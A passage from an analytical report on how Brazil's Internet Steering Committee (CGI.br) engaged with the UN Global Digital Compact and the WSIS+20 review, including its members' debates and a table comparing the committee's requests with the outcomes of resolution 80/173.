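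Governments went much further on AI than CGI.br, which had not asked for any institution. They agreed to create an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The dialogue does fit CGI.br's request for debates among all stakeholders. Neither body can make binding rules, and governments left the details for later. Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for scientific panel on AI and global dialogue* (2025) describes an early proposal from March 2025, under which the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts and member states in the General Assembly would elect a separate advisory committee of 40.

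CGI.br had asked negotiators not to pre-empt the WSIS+20 review and, as it had hoped, they left the future of the IGF's mandate to that review. But they also expected the review to identify how WSIS bodies could help carry out the Compact, which made the older process serve the newer one. According to Brant, they also established the office of the Envoy on Technology as the coordinator of global digital cooperation, so a coordinator would already be in place in New York when the WSIS review began.

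### The negotiation against the guidelines

Participants in São Paulo had intended their guidelines for multilateral processes too, and the Compact's negotiation shows how they work in practice.

Under step 3, organisers should engage everyone interested from start to finish. The Compact's facilitators did this reasonably well in 2023, when anyone could send comments, but badly once states began to negotiate the text. Brant found this stage so closed and hurried that even the Brazilian government could not contribute much to the document as a whole and had to settle for discussions on particular topics. A small non-profit organisation therefore had almost no chance of contributing.

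Under Step 2, organisers should identify stakeholders as flexibly as they can. Elsewhere in the statement, participants warned against excluding organisations because of an "outdated categorization". CGI.br's failed registration is a clear example, since the UN's rules had no category for a body that combines government with other sectors, even though the UN encourages these sectors to work together.

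The result is mixed for guideline 12, on avoiding duplication. Governments dropped the Digital Cooperation Forum but added two bodies on AI. Mozart Tenório, from the telecoms regulator, pointed out that a UN working group on AI, co-chaired by UNESCO and the ITU, had existed since 2020. Eugênio Garcia explained that this group coordinates the UN's own agencies. It does not give governments a place to debate AI with one another, so the overlap may be smaller than it looks.

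The negotiation therefore did poorly on participation, yet most of the CGI.br members who commented on the Compact liked it. The EFF, an American digital rights group that took part in NETmundial+10, warned that inclusiveness and legitimacy do not by themselves validate an outcome. The Compact suggests that a good outcome is also possible without an inclusive process, since these CGI.br members found the text surprisingly good even though the intergovernmental process largely excluded them. This weakens the claim that open processes are necessary for good results, but not the argument that people should have a say in rules that will apply to them.

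### The debate of 25 October 2024

CGI.br's members discussed the Compact a month after its adoption, with Brant and Garcia as guests. Brant thought the final text was very close to the NETmundial+10 statement. He had served on that conference's committee and his office had represented Brazil at the summit, so he had reason to see the two as consistent. Mielli rated the Compact very positively and, having taken part in that year's G20 negotiations, thought it surprisingly advanced for the international climate. But she found its view of digital governance narrower than that of NETmundial+10, where participants had also discussed how to improve the IGF to meet new challenges. Her view is better supported, because although the two texts share many general principles, governments did not accept the conference's main practical request, that the IGF monitor the Compact.

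Bia Barbosa, from the third sector, thought the Compact was so positive that it would be hard to put into practice. She worried about the gap between what Brazil said abroad and what it did at home, and asked how far the government would apply the text. Brant agreed that progress was easier internationally than in the Brazilian Congress.

He was more enthusiastic about coordination by the Secretary-General, which he thought could commit even isolationist countries to a common digital agenda. He argued that the existing arrangements had relied on good behaviour, which could no longer be expected from figures such as Elon Musk. Henriques also thought the Compact had exceeded expectations, but he was warier of relying on governments. He said that members from government often represented CGI.br abroad, and he wanted the committee to take part directly again because he thought the decisive disputes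 happened behind the scenes.

The sharpest disagreement was over terminology. Faulhaber, worried about the IGF's scope, recalled that NETmundial+10 had used "Internet governance" rather than "digital governance". The preliminary text did contain "digital governance", but participants replaced it with "Internet governance and digital policy processes". Kaspar praised this as a helpful way to combine the terms. In October it became clear that the new wording also allowed people with different views to sign the same text.

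Henriques wanted to keep Internet governance and digital governance apart. He argued that the Internet is one component of a digital world that raises much broader social questions, and that progress on regulating platforms does not necessarily change network regulation. He feared that mixing the two would damage the multistakeholder governance on which the Internet depends. He also said that some digital questions should not be CGI.br's responsibility.

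Mielli thought separation was the greater risk, because AI, data and the Internet are connected, and governments that discuss them in different places may end up with fragmented policies. James Görgen, from the development ministry, also wanted to consider the whole digital ecosystem, partly because he thought certain groups had too much influence over Internet governance. He saw the WSIS framework as dated and wanted the Brazilian government to settle its own position on the Compact. Garcia agreed that digital governance already extended beyond Internet governance, and proposed a Brazilian foreign policy strategy for digital issues.

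Henriques's distinction works well for technical matters, since engineers can allocate IP addresses without a policy on AI. But it fits awkwardly with CGI.br's own work, because the committee based its contribution to the Compact on its experience with platform regulation, which falls on the digital side of his distinction. Mielli's approach describes CGI.br's work more accurately, but it is risky, because treating everything digital as one subject gives governments a stronger case for bringing the Internet under whichever body coordinates the rest. Governments followed neither approach consistently in the Compact. They covered all these subjects in one agreement but gave AI its own panel and dialogue.

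The members did agree that CGI.br would critically read the WSIS, Compact and NETmundial+10 documents, prepare a contribution to the WSIS+20 review, and hold a public event in early 2025. Brant welcomed the plan, but said he expected the government to decide how Brazil would form its position. He also warned that the first proposals were due in March.

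## 2025 and 2026: the WSIS+20 review

Between mid-2025 and December, CGI.br sent the WSIS+20 review written comments on each of four texts from the ambassadors of Albania and Kenya, who led the process. These were a short Elements Paper published in June, a full Zero Draft on 29 August, and revisions on 7 November and 3 December. CGI.br also held a panel at the WSIS High-Level Event in July on whether WSIS met the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines. Renata Mielli moderated it, according to Digital Watch's *Revamping Decision-Making in Digital Governance and the WSIS Framework*.

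CGI.br's contributions narrowed over time. In its answers on the Elements Paper, it listed many priorities, including affordable connectivity, human rights online and digital public infrastructure. In its comments on the Zero Draft, CGI.br (2025) dealt only with the IGF, the WSIS institutions and the multistakeholder model, but proposed wording for fifteen existing paragraphs and two new ones. By November it was commenting only on the IGF's scope, outside scrutiny of the UN bodies, and the guidelines. It repeated these points in December.

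### The case against more forums

CGI.br mainly argued that new multilateral forums fragment digital policy. Digital policy issues overlap, so governments that discuss them in separate forums may adopt policies that do not fit together. Non-state groups may also have a weaker position in new forums than in familiar ones. Even where these groups can take part, following several processes costs money, which is hardest on participants from developing countries. CGI.br accepted that governments need places to cooperate, but objected to sidelining everyone else.

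The Compact was its main example because governments had made much the same commitments there as in WSIS. CGI.br wanted the UN to monitor the Compact's commitments within WSIS, without new meetings. UNGIS, the group that coordinates UN agencies on digital matters, would prepare a joint plan. The agencies in charge of each Action Line would then link their work to the Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The IGF would help with the monitoring.

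CGI.br also asked governments to recognise the São Paulo guidelines as an "appropriate standard" for improving both multistakeholder and multilateral processes, and to make the IGF the caretaker of the guidelines. People working through the IGF would develop indicators to measure whether a process follows them. CGI.br had also become more careful with its own language. In 2023 it had sent the UN a sentence calling for "multilateral" Internet governance, but now it asked the facilitators to replace "multilateral" with "multistakeholder" in a passage of the Elements Paper.

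Although it opposed new forums, CGI.br requested two new bodies. The first was a working group that the Secretary-General would convene in 2026 to redesign the IGF, whose secretariat, advisory group, leadership panel and national forums had developed piecemeal. The group would produce "concrete and binding recommendations", though CGI.br did not explain whom they would bind. The second was a permanent multistakeholder committee to advise and monitor WSIS as a whole, in particular UNGIS and CSTD. CGI.br cited a Swiss proposal as a model.

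The requests do not quite contradict the argument, because these bodies would have overseen existing institutions rather than opened another debate. But they would still have needed members, staff and money, and small organisations would have had more to follow. The committee was also politically ambitious, since CSTD is an intergovernmental body and few governments would want companies and campaigners to supervise it.

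In the Zero Draft, the facilitators had offered a more modest provision for "multistakeholder advice" to UNGIS "as appropriate", but they removed even this from Revision 1. In its *Comments on the Outcome document of the high-level meeting* (2025), CGI.br asked them to restore the phrase and repeated its request for the full committee, which was harder to grant.

### Where to discuss artificial intelligence

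The Elements Paper gave AI and data governance separate sections and pointed to other venues for discussing them. CGI.br objected that the IGF had covered both subjects for years and that leaving the forum out would lead to fragmentation.

It then proposed amendments to four paragraphs of the Zero Draft, two of which concerned the IGF's scope. One would add, after the Tunis definition of Internet governance, that Internet governance is "deeply intertwined" with other digital policy processes and emerging issues, including "Artificial Intelligence and data governance". The other would add the same phrase to the paragraph describing what the IGF discusses.

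Under the other two amendments, governments would call on the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI, which they had agreed to create in the Compact, to work closely with the IGF "as appropriate". They would ask the same of a CSTD working group on data governance.

As in 2023, CGI.br was concerned with where people discuss AI and who takes part. It did not propose rules for AI developers or users, such as banned uses, safety tests or duties for companies, though the choice of venue affects who can influence such rules. Even if governments had accepted every amendment, CGI.br would still have had to work out what it wanted the IGF to tell the new AI bodies.

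The amendments also show that Mielli's view prevailed over Percival Henriques's after the committee's October 2024 debate. In its November comments, CGI.br wrote that Internet governance and digital policy processes "cannot be separated from each other".

The paragraph numbers changed as the facilitators revised the text, but the phrase "Artificial Intelligence and data governance" never entered either paragraph.

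| Text | Date | Definition of Internet governance | Description of the IGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Draft | 29 August 2025 | Paragraph 103 | Paragraph 112 |
| Revision 1 | 7 November 2025 | Paragraph 86 | Paragraph 95 |
| Revision 2 | 3 December 2025 | Paragraph 88 | Paragraph 97 |
| Resolution 80/173 | 17 December 2025 | Paragraph 88 | Paragraph 96 |

In November, CGI.br noted that its suggestions "were not considered" and submitted them again. It did so once more in its *Comments to WSIS+20 Rev2* (2025). Neither set of comments included its earlier amendments linking the AI and data bodies to the IGF.

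The UN General Assembly adopted the final text as resolution 80/173, the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). In paragraph 88, it reaffirmed the Tunis definition without CGI.br's addition. In paragraph 96, it called the IGF the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing Internet governance issues, "including emerging issues", but didn't name any emerging issues.

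*WSIS+20* (2025), an analysis by the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, suggests why the amendments found little support. The European Union and others wanted to keep the WSIS framework technologically neutral and leave AI governance to the arrangements in the Compact. The G77 cared more about training and technology transfer. CGI.br had used technological neutrality as a reason not to reform the Action Lines, so it was in a weak position to reject the same argument about the IGF.

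The loss is limited because the IGF can still discuss AI. "Emerging issues" is broad enough to include it, and in paragraph 102 governments also asked the IGF to strengthen participation in discussions on "emerging technologies". But the new AI bodies have no instruction to work with the IGF.

### What other governments wanted

The G77 and China agreed with CGI.br on several points. In *The WSIS+20 Submission, G-77 & China Inputs* (28 July 2025), they asked for a permanent IGF whose terminology would cover "the digital realm as a whole". They also complained about overlapping institutions and wanted to align the Compact within WSIS.

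CGI.br and the G77 disagreed about who should be in charge of digital governance. The G77 and China stressed the "intergovernmental character" of WSIS and wanted the UN to lead a single model of digital governance in which governments played a central role. In *WSIS+20 Review Elements Paper* (2025), its line edits to the Elements Paper, the group also asked for recognition of a global fund to help developing countries build AI capacity. CGI.br expected that bringing the Compact into WSIS would give non-state groups more influence over the Compact, while the G77 wanted to preserve a framework in which states decide.

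Russia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan went further, describing a "crisis of the multistakeholder model" in a joint submission in February through their regional communications body, RCC (2025). They argued that the existing system artificially reduces the role of states and lets pro-Western organisations dominate, even on platforms devoted to developing countries' problems. They wanted an international legal framework for Internet governance and UN standards for global digital platforms. But they proposed that a working group including business, engineers and civil society prepare the standards, and they supported continuing the IGF.

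Their complaint about unequal influence has some merit. CGI.br made a related point when it asked the IGF to identify missing groups and plan how to attract them. It does not follow that states should take the lead, because people left out of the current forums may have no more influence over their own governments.

CGI.br disagreed with these states most clearly over enhanced cooperation, the disputed phrase from Tunis about governments' role in Internet policy. The G77 wanted to formalise it and put it into practice. CGI.br called it one of the "old and closed issues" that the Zero Draft should not reopen. That was optimistic, because many governments were still dissatisfied after two failed working groups. Some civil society campaigners looked for a compromise instead. Betancourt (2025) circulated a draft, *Text on Enhanced Cooperation*, that was meant to reflect the views of global South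 states while treating intergovernmental cooperation and the multistakeholder approach as complementary.

CGI.br sent its last comments on 8 December, and governments began their final negotiations the next day without non-state participants. CircleID's *WSIS+20* reports that some states wanted to add a governmental track to the IGF, with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the IGF refused because this would have changed its character. The compromise in paragraph 101 asks the IGF to work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders". Governments can cite that wording to argue either that they have a special place in the forum or that they don't.

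The talks nearly collapsed in December. By the 11th, negotiators had bracketed most of the 127 paragraphs to mark them as disputed. The facilitators then circulated a third revision that would stand unless someone objected, but governments challenged 55 paragraphs and the United States said it could not support the document. A fourth version also met opposition. The president of the General Assembly settled the final wording overnight, and governments adopted it by consensus on 17 December. Afterwards, the G77 complained that the text gave governments no larger role in Internet governance, and the United States distanced itself from many paragraphs.

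### Requests and results

| CGI.br's request | Result | What governments decided in resolution 80/173 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent IGF | Yes | They made it a permanent UN forum (paragraph 99) |
| Stable, larger funding for the IGF | Partly | They promised appropriate resources and invited a funding proposal, but set no amount (99, 103) |
| AI and data governance named in the IGF's scope | No | They kept the general term "emerging issues" (88, 96) |
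| Links between the UN's AI bodies and the IGF | No | They noted the work to set up the panel and welcomed the start of the dialogue, without mentioning the IGF (87) |
| Multistakeholder committee over UNGIS and CSTD | No | They asked UNGIS to foster multistakeholder dialogue (121) |
| Compact's follow-up inside WSIS | Partly | They ordered joint plans but kept a separate review of the Compact in 2027 (113, 122, 125) |
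| Working group to redesign the IGF | No | They asked the IGF to improve its own methods (101, 102) |
| São Paulo guidelines as a standard | Partly | They took note of them as a contribution to Internet governance (94) |
| IGF as the guidelines' caretaker | No | They gave nobody this task |
| No reopening of enhanced cooperation | Mostly | They reaffirmed the Tunis provisions and recalled the second working group, but started no new process (91, 92) |

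A match between a CGI.br request and the resolution does not prove that CGI.br influenced the text. The IGF would probably have become permanent without CGI.br, because the proposal had broad support. CGI.br asked for a permanent IGF in its answers on the Elements Paper, but so did the G77, and the facilitators included it in the Zero Draft before CGI.br wrote its detailed comments. GDRC (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, also welcomed the decision, and CircleID reports that nobody challenged it in the final negotiations.

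CGI.br's influence is more plausible in the case of the São Paulo guidelines. It had convened the conference that produced them, and it asked for a reference to them in its comments on the Zero Draft. When Revision 1 included one, CGI.br welcomed it and asked the facilitators to keep it, and the reference stayed in the final text. The wording is weak, however, because "take note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval in UN texts, and governments linked the guidelines to Internet governance, not to their own multilateral negotiations. Still, all 193 member states accepted the mention, which a CircleID article calls a small but important step.

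CGI.br had also suggested that, under UNGIS's coordination, the agencies responsible for each Action Line prepare plans connecting their work to the Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals. In paragraph 113 of the resolution, governments asked for almost exactly that. They were more cautious about the Compact as a whole. CGI.br had supported wording under which the joint plan would "integrate" the Compact's commitments into WSIS, but governments agreed only that the plan should "strengthen coherence" between the two.

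### Brazil's government and CGI.br

Brazil negotiated through the G77 and also submitted its own proposals. The Global Network Initiative, a group that works on freedom of expression and privacy, followed the review in several G77 countries, including Brazil. Its *Looking Back* (2026) warns that members' positions did not always match the bloc's, so the G77's texts do not reliably show what Brazil wanted.

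According to CADE's *Brazil's proposals for the WSIS+20 Zero Draft emphasise equity, multistakeholder participation*, the Brazilian government supported a permanent IGF and participation by all stakeholders, as CGI.br did. But it gave much more attention to development than CGI.br, asking for finance, technology transfer and training so that poorer countries could take part fully. The only funding that CGI.br's comments on the Zero Draft discuss is for the IGF. On AI, the government stressed human oversight and ways to reduce risks, which is closer to a substantive position than CGI.br's amendments about venues.

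The government and CGI.br also differed over the role of states. In the preface to CGI.br's Portuguese edition of the resolution, published in April 2026, Ambassador Eugênio Garcia says that the government defends a multilateral system that responds to the "global majority" and respects digital sovereignty. He presents this alongside support for the multistakeholder model. CGI.br wanted non-state groups to take part in intergovernmental decisions and to monitor the UN bodies that carry them out.

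Pedro Amaral, the justice ministry's national secretary for digital rights, asked for regulation and cooperation to make digital technologies trustworthy and secure. Karine Kraemer, of the ministry of management and innovation, wrote about inequality in AI infrastructure, control over data and technical skills. She also suggested a permanent office for Internet governance, though CGI.br generally wanted to avoid such additions.

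Despite these differences, CGI.br members joined Brazil's delegation to the General Assembly, according to Garcia. This got them into the high-level meeting, though as part of a government's team. CGI.br had not gained such access at the 2024 summit.

### The follow-up in 2026

CGI.br's Portuguese edition makes the resolution easier for Brazilians to use, but it does not contribute to the work that governments ordered for 2026. The committee's 2025 comments are a better guide to what CGI.br wanted from that work.

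The most urgent task was funding the IGF. Governments invited the Secretary-General to submit a proposal during the General Assembly's 80th session, which ran until early September 2026. CGI.br had suggested combining UN funds with donations from countries, organisations and companies, and creating a permanent fundraising arrangement within the IGF. The forum's new status does not guarantee it a larger budget, because the resolution makes its resources subject to the UN's normal budget procedures.

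UNGIS had to prepare a joint plan for WSIS and the Compact with its existing resources and present it to CSTD in 2026. ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* lists the plan among the group's new tasks, along with helping the agencies prepare their Action Line plans by 2027. For CGI.br, much depended on whether the plan would give the IGF a regular part in monitoring. Governments had promised only that the IGF could contribute to the Compact's review in 2027.

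The UN scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026 in Geneva, together with the WSIS Forum, an annual meeting organised by several UN agencies. An inter-agency group was due to report there on the UN's AI training for developing countries and any gaps in it. Holding the two events together fitted CGI.br's request that the UN coordinate its calendar so that people could afford to attend. However, CGI.br had wanted the dialogue to be more closely connected to the IGF.

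CircleID reported a plan for a working group on improving the IGF, under the forum's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which helps prepare the annual meeting. By May 2026 the advisory group had a new chair, Jennifer Chung, according to ICANN's *Geopolitical, Legislative, and Regulatory Developments Update* (2026). She had helped coordinate the informal board that connected stakeholders with the WSIS+20 facilitators, so she knew the demands for reform well. The working group could take up many of CGI.br's ideas, but it would lack the mandate from the Secretary-General that CGI.br had requested.
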